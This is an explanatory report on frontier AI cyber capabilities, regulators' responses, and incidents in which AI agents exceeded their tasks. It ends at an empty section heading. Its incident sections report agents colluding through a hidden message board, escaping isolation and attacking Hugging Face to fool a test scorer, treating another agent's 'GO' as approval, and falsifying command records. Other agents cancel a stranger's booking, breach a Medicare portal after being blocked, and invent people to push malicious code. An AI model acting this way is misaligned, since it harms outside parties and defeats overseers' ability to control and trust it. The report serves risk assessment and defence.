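The same day, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the biggest American banks to the Treasury to make sure they knew of the risk and were taking precautions. They invited the chiefs of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, none of which was a named launch partner. JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon, whose bank was a launch partner, could not attend. Most of this account comes from unnamed sources, but Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television.

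On 29 April Canada's banking regulator emailed the technology, security and risk chiefs of the country's banks and insurers. The email gave Mythos as an example of models that "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation". Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* that regulators rarely name products. Officials blacked out some of the advice before releasing the email.

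On 15 May the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury called on firms to take "active steps". They wanted boards to understand the risk and firms to fix more flaws faster, track suppliers' and open-source software, limit what an intruder could reach, and recover quickly. They said in a footnote that none of these expectations was new. Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) still treats the statement as a clear signal of how the FCA will apply its existing rules.

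The European Central Bank, which supervises about 111 of the largest banks in the euro area, called them to a meeting on 26 May. It urged the American banks among them, some of which had the model, to share what they had learned with the European banks, which did not have it. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, said in a Financial Times interview carried by The Irish Times that lack of access was "not an excuse for inaction", because malicious actors might have the technology soon. Earlier in the month he had gone further, saying that lack of access made action more critical, according to Free Malaysia Today's *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026). His reasoning is sound, because a bank without the model faces the same attackers but can't use it to find its own flaws first.

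Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, also chairs the Financial Stability Board, where finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 countries meet. Mint, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic agreed at Bailey's request to brief the board's members. Anthropic had also agreed to a White House request not to distribute the model more widely, which left companies and regulators in other countries worried that American firms had an unfair advantage in defence.

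### The outside test

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in April, describes how the model performed against a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete them all, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

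Performance was uneven across the runs. If three runs completed all 32 steps and the overall average was 22, the seven failed runs averaged about 18, not far ahead of Opus 4.6. Ten attempts is also a small sample, and the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 11% and 60%.

The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one. It had no defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. The model also started with access to the network and explicit instructions to attack. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had given it access, but that nobody could yet say whether it could do the same to well-defended ones. Big banks employ people to watch their networks around the clock, so the test is probably better evidence about their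 smaller suppliers than about the banks themselves.

In May the institute tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck. The Cooling Tower result is more informative, because the version tested in April had got stuck there and no model had finished it before. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) identifies the newer version as the one Glasswing partners had received in April. If so, the institute's first test understated the capabilities of the model those organisations were using.

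### Marcus's objections

The day after the announcement, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that there was no need to panic yet. He wrote that the model had an easier job than a real attacker because the demonstration ran without sandboxing, which keeps a hijacked program away from the rest of the machine. He added that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work in a simplified setting, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models.

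He has a point about the sandbox, and later tests only partly address it. In ExploitBench, one of the benchmarks Epoch AI reviewed, models have to exploit 41 real flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine with the standard protections on. Mythos Preview made a big jump there too, but the test ends once the model can run its own code inside the browser's sandbox, and a real attacker would still have to escape the sandbox.

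Marcus's point about open models is a good reason to be less impressed by Anthropic, but it should not reassure a bank. If anyone can already download models that do part of this work, attackers already have part of the ability, and the bank has less time than Anthropic's announcement implied.

In May, Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* responded to a different alarm, over METR's graph of time horizons. The graph shows the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model completes 50% of the time. Mythos had reached about sixteen hours. Marcus objected that 50% is a low bar, that the tasks come only from software development, and that on a broader index Mythos was "not actually far off trend". The essay does not rebut the cyberattack tests, because it does not discuss them.

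His point about reliability matters a great deal to a company that wants to hand work to a model, since an agent that gets half the ledger wrong is useless. Attackers need much less reliability because they can try repeatedly and may need only one success. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, and with ten attempts it is 97%. These figures are too high for a well-guarded network, where defenders would notice some of the failures and respond. Even so, a model may be far too unreliable for a bank to use on its accounts and still be good enough to attack the bank's suppliers.

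Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, later accused Anthropic of a "scare, hype, release" routine that he traces to OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. Several of GPT-2's authors later moved to Anthropic. Marcus may be right about the company's motive, but that suspicion is mainly a reason to want somebody else to test the model, and the institute had done so within weeks.

### How a published fix gives away the flaw

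When a software maker publishes a patch to fix a flaw, anyone can compare the new version with the old one to find the flaw. An attacker can then write an exploit and break into any system whose owner has not yet installed the patch. This has always been possible, but it used to take skilled people days or weeks, and companies planned their patching around that delay.

Elderson told the Financial Times that someone might now work back from a patch to the flaw it fixes "maybe in 30 minutes". This is a supervisor's rough estimate, and it covers only finding the flaw. The attacker still needs an exploit, but the evidence for Mythos Preview's advantage is strongest in developing exploits.

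The danger lasts from the moment an attack becomes possible until the company installs the patch. Counting both from the day the patch comes out:

days of exposure = days until installation − days until an attack is possible

If the result is negative, the exposure is zero. Suppose a company takes 30 days to install a patch and attackers need 14 days to produce an exploit. The company is exposed for 16 days. If attackers can produce the exploit immediately, it is exposed for all 30 days, even though it has changed nothing and doesn't use AI.

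| Days until the company installs the patch | Days exposed if an attack takes 14 days to prepare | Days exposed if an attack is possible at once |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 16 | 30 |
| 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |

Companies that patched within two weeks had no exposure of this kind before and now have some. They still do much better than the slow company, but a security chief who reported last year that the risk was under control could not report the same today, even if her team had met every deadline.

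The 30 days in the example are the worst case for a company that patches on a fixed day each month. If patches arrive evenly through the month, the average wait is 15 days. When attackers needed 14 days, the average exposure was a little over 4 days. When they need none, the worst-case exposure nearly doubles and the average more than triples, to 15 days.

The number of patches has grown as well. Epoch AI counted newly recorded serious flaws at 21 notable organisations that had used Mythos Preview, and found that the count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. A company whose software followed the May figure would have 3.6 times as many serious patches to install. With the longer worst-case window (30 days instead of 16), its total exposure, measured as flaws multiplied by days exposed, would be nearly seven times what it was. This gives a rough indication of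 how much faster companies must patch to keep their exposure from growing. It is not a forecast of break-ins, because no company runs all of that software and most exposed days pass without an attack.

The formula also leaves out flaws that attackers find before the software maker does, which have no patch yet. Against those, a company depends on its other defences, such as logging, strict login rules and separation between parts of its network.

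### What banks changed

Banks with access used the model on their own systems. In May, Reuters reported that large American banks were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses it had flagged. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* quotes Dimon as saying in April that the model had revealed many vulnerabilities, and adds that Morgan Stanley and BNY were also testing it. In its 22 May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic credits the model with helping a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. That fraud relied on a hijacked email account and faked phone calls, so the case provides no evidence about patching.

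Banks without access to the model received instructions from the ECB. On 7 July Claudia Buch (2026), who chairs its supervisory board, wrote to the chief executives of the banks it supervises directly. Her letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, required each bank to submit an action plan by 31 October. It recommends preparing for larger and more frequent batches of patches, starting with internet-facing systems, and writing faster fixes into contracts with IT suppliers. It also recommends regularly testing backups and restoration, and running exercises in which a fast attack hits many systems at once. To limit access, it recommends giving people and programs only the permissions they need, requiring more than a password to log in, and dividing networks so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest.

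The letter came out with a warning from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole. According to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026), the board raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026) reports the board's view that frontier AI models can carry out full-scale cyberattacks autonomously. The AI Security Institute's test supports that view only for a network with no defenders, a qualification the board's wording omits.

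A bank that speeds up to weekly patching has less time to test whether a patch breaks something, and it may have to take services offline more often. In *Frontier AI*, the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a trade body for banks, asked supervisors to accept more downtime and to reduce other demands on the specialists needed for patching. Buch made one such concession in her letter by moving the ECB's yearly IT risk questionnaire from September to the following February.

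Other authorities were less insistent. Francesco Canepa of Reuters reported in July that the Bank of England preferred to share knowledge of vulnerabilities with banks and had set no public deadlines. In the US, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued for lighter oversight of lower-risk uses of AI.

On 6 October, Anthropic also widened access to the model by expanding its Cyber Verification Program, which lets qualified security professionals use its most capable models with fewer blocks on cyber work. A bank's security team could now apply, six months after the first partners had started.

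It is clear what supervisors asked the European banks to do, but hard to tell from outside how much the banks have changed. The banks send their action plans to supervisors, and the ECB promised to share its comparison of the plans with the banks.

### Was the warning borne out?

Anthropic made several claims in April, and they have fared differently.

By 22 May, Anthropic and six outside security firms had checked 1,752 flaws in open-source software that Claude Mythos Preview had rated as high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as genuine but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical, so the model's severity ratings tended to be too high. Anthropic's partners searched their own code and reported more than ten thousand serious flaws in total, but outsiders have had less chance to check those.

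The jump in exploit-writing ability also looks real. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, which mostly measures that skill, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The margin of error is wide, from 3 to 13 months ahead. This does not contradict Marcus, who was discussing a much broader index. The AI Security Institute also shortened its estimate of how long AI cyber capabilities take to double, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, although the institute could not say whether this was a new pace or a one-time jump.

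The claimed leap in finding flaws is more doubtful. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic gave its partners up to $100 million in credits, so the surge in recorded flaws may partly come from people looking harder. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools, which had already checked the same code. Mythos Preview does seem to raise fewer false alarms and judge better which flaws matter, which saves the people who check them a lot of time.

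Anthropic also predicted that such abilities would spread before long, and they did. Within seven months of Anthropic's announcement, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 built Firefox exploits during the patch window, using fixes that had not yet reached users.

The evidence is weakest for the severe harm that Anthropic feared. In June, sceptics could still point out that GPT-5.5, which was close to Mythos Preview on several benchmarks, had come out without a cyber catastrophe. That is poor evidence either way, because we would expect no catastrophe if the warning was exaggerated or if people acted on it in time.

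By 22 May, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. That count was early, because the usual deadline for disclosure is 90 days, and Anthropic thought it was missing some patches. Still, several maintainers said they were badly short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

### Re-rating exposure without access

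When someone credibly shows that a model has a new cyberattack ability, a company should reassess its exposure, whether or not it has access to that model. Buch comes close to this rule in her letter. She wants banks' risk measures to cover their own use of such models and their "indirect exposure to them". The rule applied again in September, when OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyberattack.

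Companies should rarely treat a developer's warning as credible without outside confirmation. Here, maintainers had confirmed and patched the published flaws on the first day, and the AI Security Institute reported its test the same month. Waiting for the institute would have delayed a company by about three weeks at most, which seems reasonable if it avoids reacting to every announcement. In the meantime, the company could have listed its internet-facing systems, which it would need to do whatever the test showed.

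The haulage company will never have Mythos Preview, and its IT contractor installs patches once a month. Customers track deliveries on a website, staff log in from home through a gateway, and an old server that outsiders cannot reach directly stores drivers' hours. After the institute's report, the company recalculates its exposure, assuming that attacks begin as soon as a patch is released. On that assumption, monthly patching leaves the website and the gateway exposed for up to 30 days, so the company has the contractor patch them within two days and writes that deadline into the contract. The server can stay on the monthly cycle, provided that an intruder on the website cannot reach it from there. The company also tries restoring a week of invoices from its backup, which it has never done before.

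The invoice agent keeps its permissions and its two clerks. Mythos Preview's skill at breaking into networks has little bearing on whether that arrangement is right. Bank supervisors began asking that kind of question in October.

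## The Hugging Face attack and other cases of agents exceeding their task

Claude Mythos Preview alarmed the banks because of what attackers might do with such a model. In July 2026, a developer's own agents attacked another company without being asked to. A company that runs agents has to treat this attack as a different kind of warning, because its own agents might do something similar. That risk depends on how closely its agents and the systems around them resemble those involved in the attack.

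### What happened in July

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Some tasks are impossible because the flaw can't be used to reach the flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from those 198.

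OpenAI meant these agents to work separately and without internet access. But they could install software from a shared internal store, and some of them found ways to use it as a message board and to reach the internet through it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and shared more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data.

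OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. But of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Selection may explain part of that rate, since the agents that found the board were often already looking for a way to cheat.

The attack also did not raise the agents' scores. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they got each flag. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they got the flags.

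Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some refused to take part. One agent hesitated, then carried on after another posted "GO", which the first took as authorisation. A company that runs several agents together should make sure that a message from one never counts as approval for another.

### Who noticed first

In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the software store. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the messages, and the tests resumed. The people in charge of the repair did not realise what the messages meant, and by 8 July the agents had a new board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

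The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI's alarm did not go off until 19 July. OpenAI linked the alarm to the intrusion the next day and told the public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and heard that they no longer worked.

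The victim stopped the attack six days before the developer's alarm. OpenAI can read its agents' reasoning and has a large security team, and few adopters have either advantage. An adopter probably can't rely on its supplier to notice a misbehaving agent first.

OpenAI says its current monitors, which read an agent's chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts), would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI reached this conclusion after the event, when it had already tuned the monitors to this kind of behaviour. In July it had similar monitors but had not switched them on for these tests. Companies can easily make the same mistake by monitoring their approved agents but not their trial projects.

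One of OpenAI's new rules is easy to copy. After the most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they should pause the activity.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. On 26 August its largest planned run was still on hold. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI announced a wider pause in September, covering training and testing of its most capable models, after an agent in training got round a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The August repairs had evidently not been enough. Both pauses suggest OpenAI was seriously worried about its own research systems. But the pauses mostly concerned future models, and OpenAI says the July attack did not affect customers' data or the products they were using. The pauses alone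 therefore gave customers no reason to pause their own agents.

### What METR could check

Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free model use for its analysis. It had about 1,300 transcripts, too much text for three people to read, so it left much of the reading to AI agents it calls "often-unreliable".

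OpenAI set the dates, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also points out, and could remove non-public information. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, six of which closely matched questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. METR says that, except where noted in its report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. A bigger problem for adopters is that METR agreed not to examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, or how well the safeguards worked.

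The safeguards matter most to a customer, and the evidence about them comes only from OpenAI. The tests ran without many of the protections OpenAI applies to its commercial models. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym "can drop over 100x" with ChatGPT's system prompt and harness. A system prompt is the standing instructions a model receives before any request, and a harness is the software that passes it tasks and carries out its actions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that its production protections would have detected the incident as unsafe.

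Even if the hundredfold figure is right, it applies to ChatGPT's harness and prompt. A company that builds its own agent on the same model usually writes its own prompt and chooses its own harness, so it should not assume it gets the same protection.

METR also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained false records. The agents had found a way to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The examples METR found were small and obvious tests, and the agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than people, but METR could not rule out subtler cases. A company that investigates an incident using only the agent's own log may therefore be relying on a record the agent could alter.

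### Other breaches, in tests and outside them

In July Anthropic disclosed that Claude had entered three organisations' systems during safety tests. Braddish attributes this to internet access that Anthropic had given the model by mistake (*Anthropic’s Claude AI model hacked three companies during safety testing*). In August Meta reported a breach of another company with the same cause, according to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*. METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

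A sceptic could reasonably call these cases laboratory accidents, because the developers told the agents to hack something and then failed to contain them. On this view, the cases have no bearing on an agent that books train tickets.

The gym case in Information Age's headline is the best answer to that, because it involved an ordinary customer making a routine request. An Australian man asked his AI assistant to book him into a sold-out fitness class. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes how the assistant found a flaw in the booking system and used it to reserve classes months beyond the normal limit. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it found that the system let one user cancel another's place, and it cancelled a stranger's. ASD (2026), the Australian government's signals and cyber security agency, noted that the user had not explicitly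 approved this and that the agent could not undo it. ASD was relying on an ABC News report, and a single case does not show how often this happens.

An OpenAI agent did something similar in June. Its task was to find public statistics on spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*, when the website of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, blocked one of its requests, the agent got in through a flaw. It read internal files and, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* reports, wrote files to a server. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying the agent was not believed to have reached personal information.

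This happened during OpenAI's own evaluations, so it does not show how a commercial product behaves, but looking up health statistics is ordinary office work. In both Australian cases, an agent doing a routine task met a refusal or a limit and tried to get around it.

### Ten runs out of 122

Unlike the other reports, the *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. It covers 122 runs of a cyber security challenge in late July. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that nobody had authorised. In the worst of these, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. The project's human maintainer refused the code.

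Ten out of 122 is 8.2%, though allowing for chance, the underlying rate could be from about 4.5% to 14%. The 8.2% is an average over seven models that behaved very differently, so it is not a reliable estimate of how often agents in general go wrong.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
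| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5% to 14% |

The average would have been higher if AISI had run Mythos 5 more often and the other models less. The intervals are also too narrow because they treat the runs as independent. But one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had set up. Most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity.

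The conditions were unusual as well. To see the most the models could do, AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It had also set up some runs wrongly, so that the agent believed there was no solution within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

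A company that keeps filters on and gives its agents ordinary tasks should expect a much lower rate than the 8.2% found in hacking challenges. Nobody has measured how much lower, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Even a low rate can matter to a company that uses agents heavily, so judging the risk requires the number of tasks as well as the rate. If the rate were a hundred times lower, or about 0.08%, a company whose agents carry out 2,500 tasks a year would have about two incidents a year. The hundredfold drop is an untested assumption, so this is an illustration and not a forecast.

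### Would it happen here?

Since nobody can give an adopter a rate, it has to compare conditions. Five questions cover most of what mattered in these incidents.

**Is it the same model, or one from the same family?** AISI's figures suggest that the choice of model matters a lot under identical conditions. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible for the July attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could buy. That small share is somewhat reassuring, but comparing the two models' tendencies would also require knowing how many agents ran on each. GPT-5.6 Sol agents did copy some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

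**Does it have the same tools?** An agent that can write and run its own code has far more room to improvise than one that can only fill in three fields on a form. But the gym case shows that a badly built form may be enough to let an agent exceed its task.

AISI allowed internet access on purpose, Anthropic and Meta allowed it by accident, and OpenAI's agents got it through a service that was supposed to deliver software. A company adopting an agent should therefore ask what the agent could reach through every system it touches, not only what its settings permit.

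**Does it have the same safeguards?** These include the supplier's filters, the harness, and any monitoring that can stop an action before it takes effect.

OpenAI found that the July attack mostly involved agents that spent an enormous amount of reasoning on their tasks and rarely gave up on impossible ones. Some tried riskier things as they went on. An adopter should therefore ask whether its own agent's tasks are as long, what the agent does when it cannot finish, and whether "I couldn't do this" is an acceptable result.

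Suppose the haulage company adds a customer-service assistant that tells people where their deliveries are and lets them reschedule them. Its IT contractor also starts using a coding agent to maintain the delivery-tracking website. The agent has production access, which means it can change the live site.

| Question | The July attack | Customer-service assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
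| Model | mostly an unreleased OpenAI model, some GPT-5.6 Sol | a small model from another developer | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Tools | ran its own code | looks up and rebooks deliveries | runs its own code |
| Network | a shared software store, and the internet through it | the delivery database only | a software store, the internet and the live site |
| Safeguards | most production protections absent | supplier's filters and harness | supplier's filters, contractor's own harness |
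| Length of task | up to several days, often impossible | a few minutes | several hours, sometimes impossible |

The assistant has almost nothing in common with the agents in the July attack, so the report gives the company almost no reason to change it. But the gym case is much closer to the company's situation, so the company should check that the database itself stops one customer from moving another's delivery, whatever the assistant requests. If it doesn't, the company should fix that fault whether or not it uses AI.

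The coding agent matches on nearly every row. The contractor can keep the agent but should remove its production access, have it work on a copy of the site, and have a person release each change. The contractor should also limit downloads to an approved list, make sure the agent can't reach anything else through the software store, and set a time limit after which the agent reports what it has failed to do. If the contractor can't separate the copy from the live site this month, it should pause the agent until it can.

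The same incident report therefore justifies leaving one agent's permissions unchanged and moving the other down a permission tier. A single policy for all of a company's AI would be wrong for at least one of these agents.

### Eighty-three days

The Medicare case shows how long news of an incident can take to reach the government affected. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the intrusion to 19 June, Australian time, and reports that OpenAI had documented it by 12 August. OpenAI found it during a wider review of its agents' activity, begun partly because of the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Someone saw the email the next day, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and said the company had taken "way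 too long".

The email came 83 days after the intrusion. For the first 54 days, OpenAI either had not found the intrusion or had not yet written it up. For the remaining 29 days, it knew about the intrusion but had not told the agency. OpenAI later admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

A rule requiring suppliers to give notice within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened only the second period. If the 72 hours had started on 12 August, notice would have arrived on 15 August, 26 days earlier but still 57 days after the event. To shorten the first period, an organisation has to detect intrusions itself, as Hugging Face did.

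### What to put in the contract

The agents behind the intrusions at Hugging Face and Services Australia came from OpenAI's own research, not from a service either organisation had bought, so a customer contract might not have helped. A company that lets a supplier's model into its systems is in a better position, because it can set terms before anything goes wrong. The terms proposed here are based on what went wrong in these cases.

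The supplier should tell the adopter within 72 hours of having good reason to suspect that a model has acted outside its task in the adopter's systems. The supplier should not wait for the investigation to end, and a short first message is enough. The adopter should name a person and a deputy to receive it, since a shared inbox may add a day or more of delay.

Some contracts may define a security incident as unauthorised access to customer data that the supplier holds. That definition would exclude an intrusion like the one at Medicare, because the agent entered the agency's own system and apparently took no personal data. The definition should cover any action by the supplier's model that goes beyond what the adopter has authorised.

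An adopter would also like to hear about serious incidents elsewhere that involve the same model version. Suppliers will probably resist, because such notices could expose other customers or reveal unpatched flaws. A reasonable compromise would be to send notices only for confirmed incidents, listing the model version, the kinds of tools involved and which safeguards were off. That would answer most of the five questions without naming anyone.

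The supplier should keep a full record of the agent's actions somewhere the agent can't write to, and give the adopter a copy on request. Because of the false records METR found, the adopter should also keep the logs of the systems the agent acts on. If the agent's log shows that it read one invoice and the payment system's log shows that it changed ten, the adopter at least knows something is wrong.

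Both sides also have to keep these records long enough. If Services Australia had deleted its logs after 30 days, the evidence would have been gone almost eight weeks before OpenAI's email. If it had deleted them after 90 days, the evidence would have lasted a week after the email. Six months seems a sensible minimum, with longer retention where storage is cheap and the logs contain little personal information.

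In its email to Services Australia, OpenAI offered a briefing and "supporting evidence as available". A contract should require this kind of cooperation, with a deadline and a named engineer. For serious incidents, the adopter should be able to bring in an outside investigator. METR's work at OpenAI is a useful precedent, but its agreed scope excluded the safeguards. An adopter's investigator should be free to examine whether the safeguards worked, and the supplier should not be able to redact evidence about the adopter's own systems.

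A large bank may get most of this. The haulage company buys its model on standard terms it has no chance of changing, but its IT contractor is about its own size and wants to keep the account. The contractor can agree to pass on any notice from the model's supplier within one working day, keep the website's logs for six months, and switch the coding agent off when the finance manager asks.

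## GPT-6 Astra's restricted release

The haulage company's IT contractor runs its coding agent on GPT-5.6 Sol. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, and the contractor would like to switch. But Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical for cyberattack. Most of the evidence about whether to allow the switch comes from Astra's system card, which is very long and includes many results that don't matter to an ordinary customer.

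### From "cannot rule out" to a release

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that after a few days of internal tests the company "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra. The term "critical" comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which includes a rating system for AI risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave this finding about Astra and the Hugging Face attack as reasons for stronger safeguards during training.

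By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra reached the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. Zero-days are flaws that have no patch because the software's maker doesn't know about them.

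The strongest evidence came from OpenAI's experts, who had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised it but could not give it ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on the browser, but the experts then realised that their copy lacked some of the normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break the official release. It broke the operating system within 12 hours.

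The framework allows the release of a model rated Critical if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an internal advisory group made a recommendation and the company's leaders then decided, using a report on the safeguards that the public can read only in summary. The principle is sound, since pharmacies also stock dangerous drugs such as morphine under safeguards. But here the company that profits from the sale also decides whether the safeguards are adequate.

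Astra's release restricts what the model will do more than who can buy it. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got it first, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers due to follow within days. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that, at launch, customers could use it for defensive tasks such as secure code review but not to create exploits. According to the card, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit with ordinary access, and 92% with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for vetted defenders.

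OpenAI warns that its checks may also slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long agent tasks with no obvious link to security. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, a user may be able to review a paused task and continue. Through the programming interface (API), the task stops, so a company that runs an agent overnight should find out what happens to a half-finished job.

### Which version produced the number

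The contractor would get Astra with its ordinary safeguards, but many of the published numbers come from other configurations. The hacking scores in *Path to Astra* are for Astra with Daybreak Blue access. For some biology tests, OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse dangerous requests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, evaluated a near-final version.

Comparisons with rivals have the same problem. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* points out that some of the Claude scores in OpenAI's launch table come from Mythos, which has fewer filters than Fable 5.1, the version on general sale. Even OpenAI's figures for its own older models change. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round an automatic reviewer's refusal in 5% of runs in the main part of the card and 7.3% in an appendix, after OpenAI had slightly updated the test. A difference of two or three points between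 cards therefore means little.

A model may also have seen an older test's answers in training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses known browser flaws, but OpenAI suspects that the model had seen some of them in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different one it recalled. On flaws disclosed after its training data ended, its best success rate was 31.5%. The two scores are not quite comparable, because ExploitBench gives full credit for one success in five attempts. Still, 31.5% is the better guide to how well Astra exploits flaws it has never seen.

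### With the safeguards on and off

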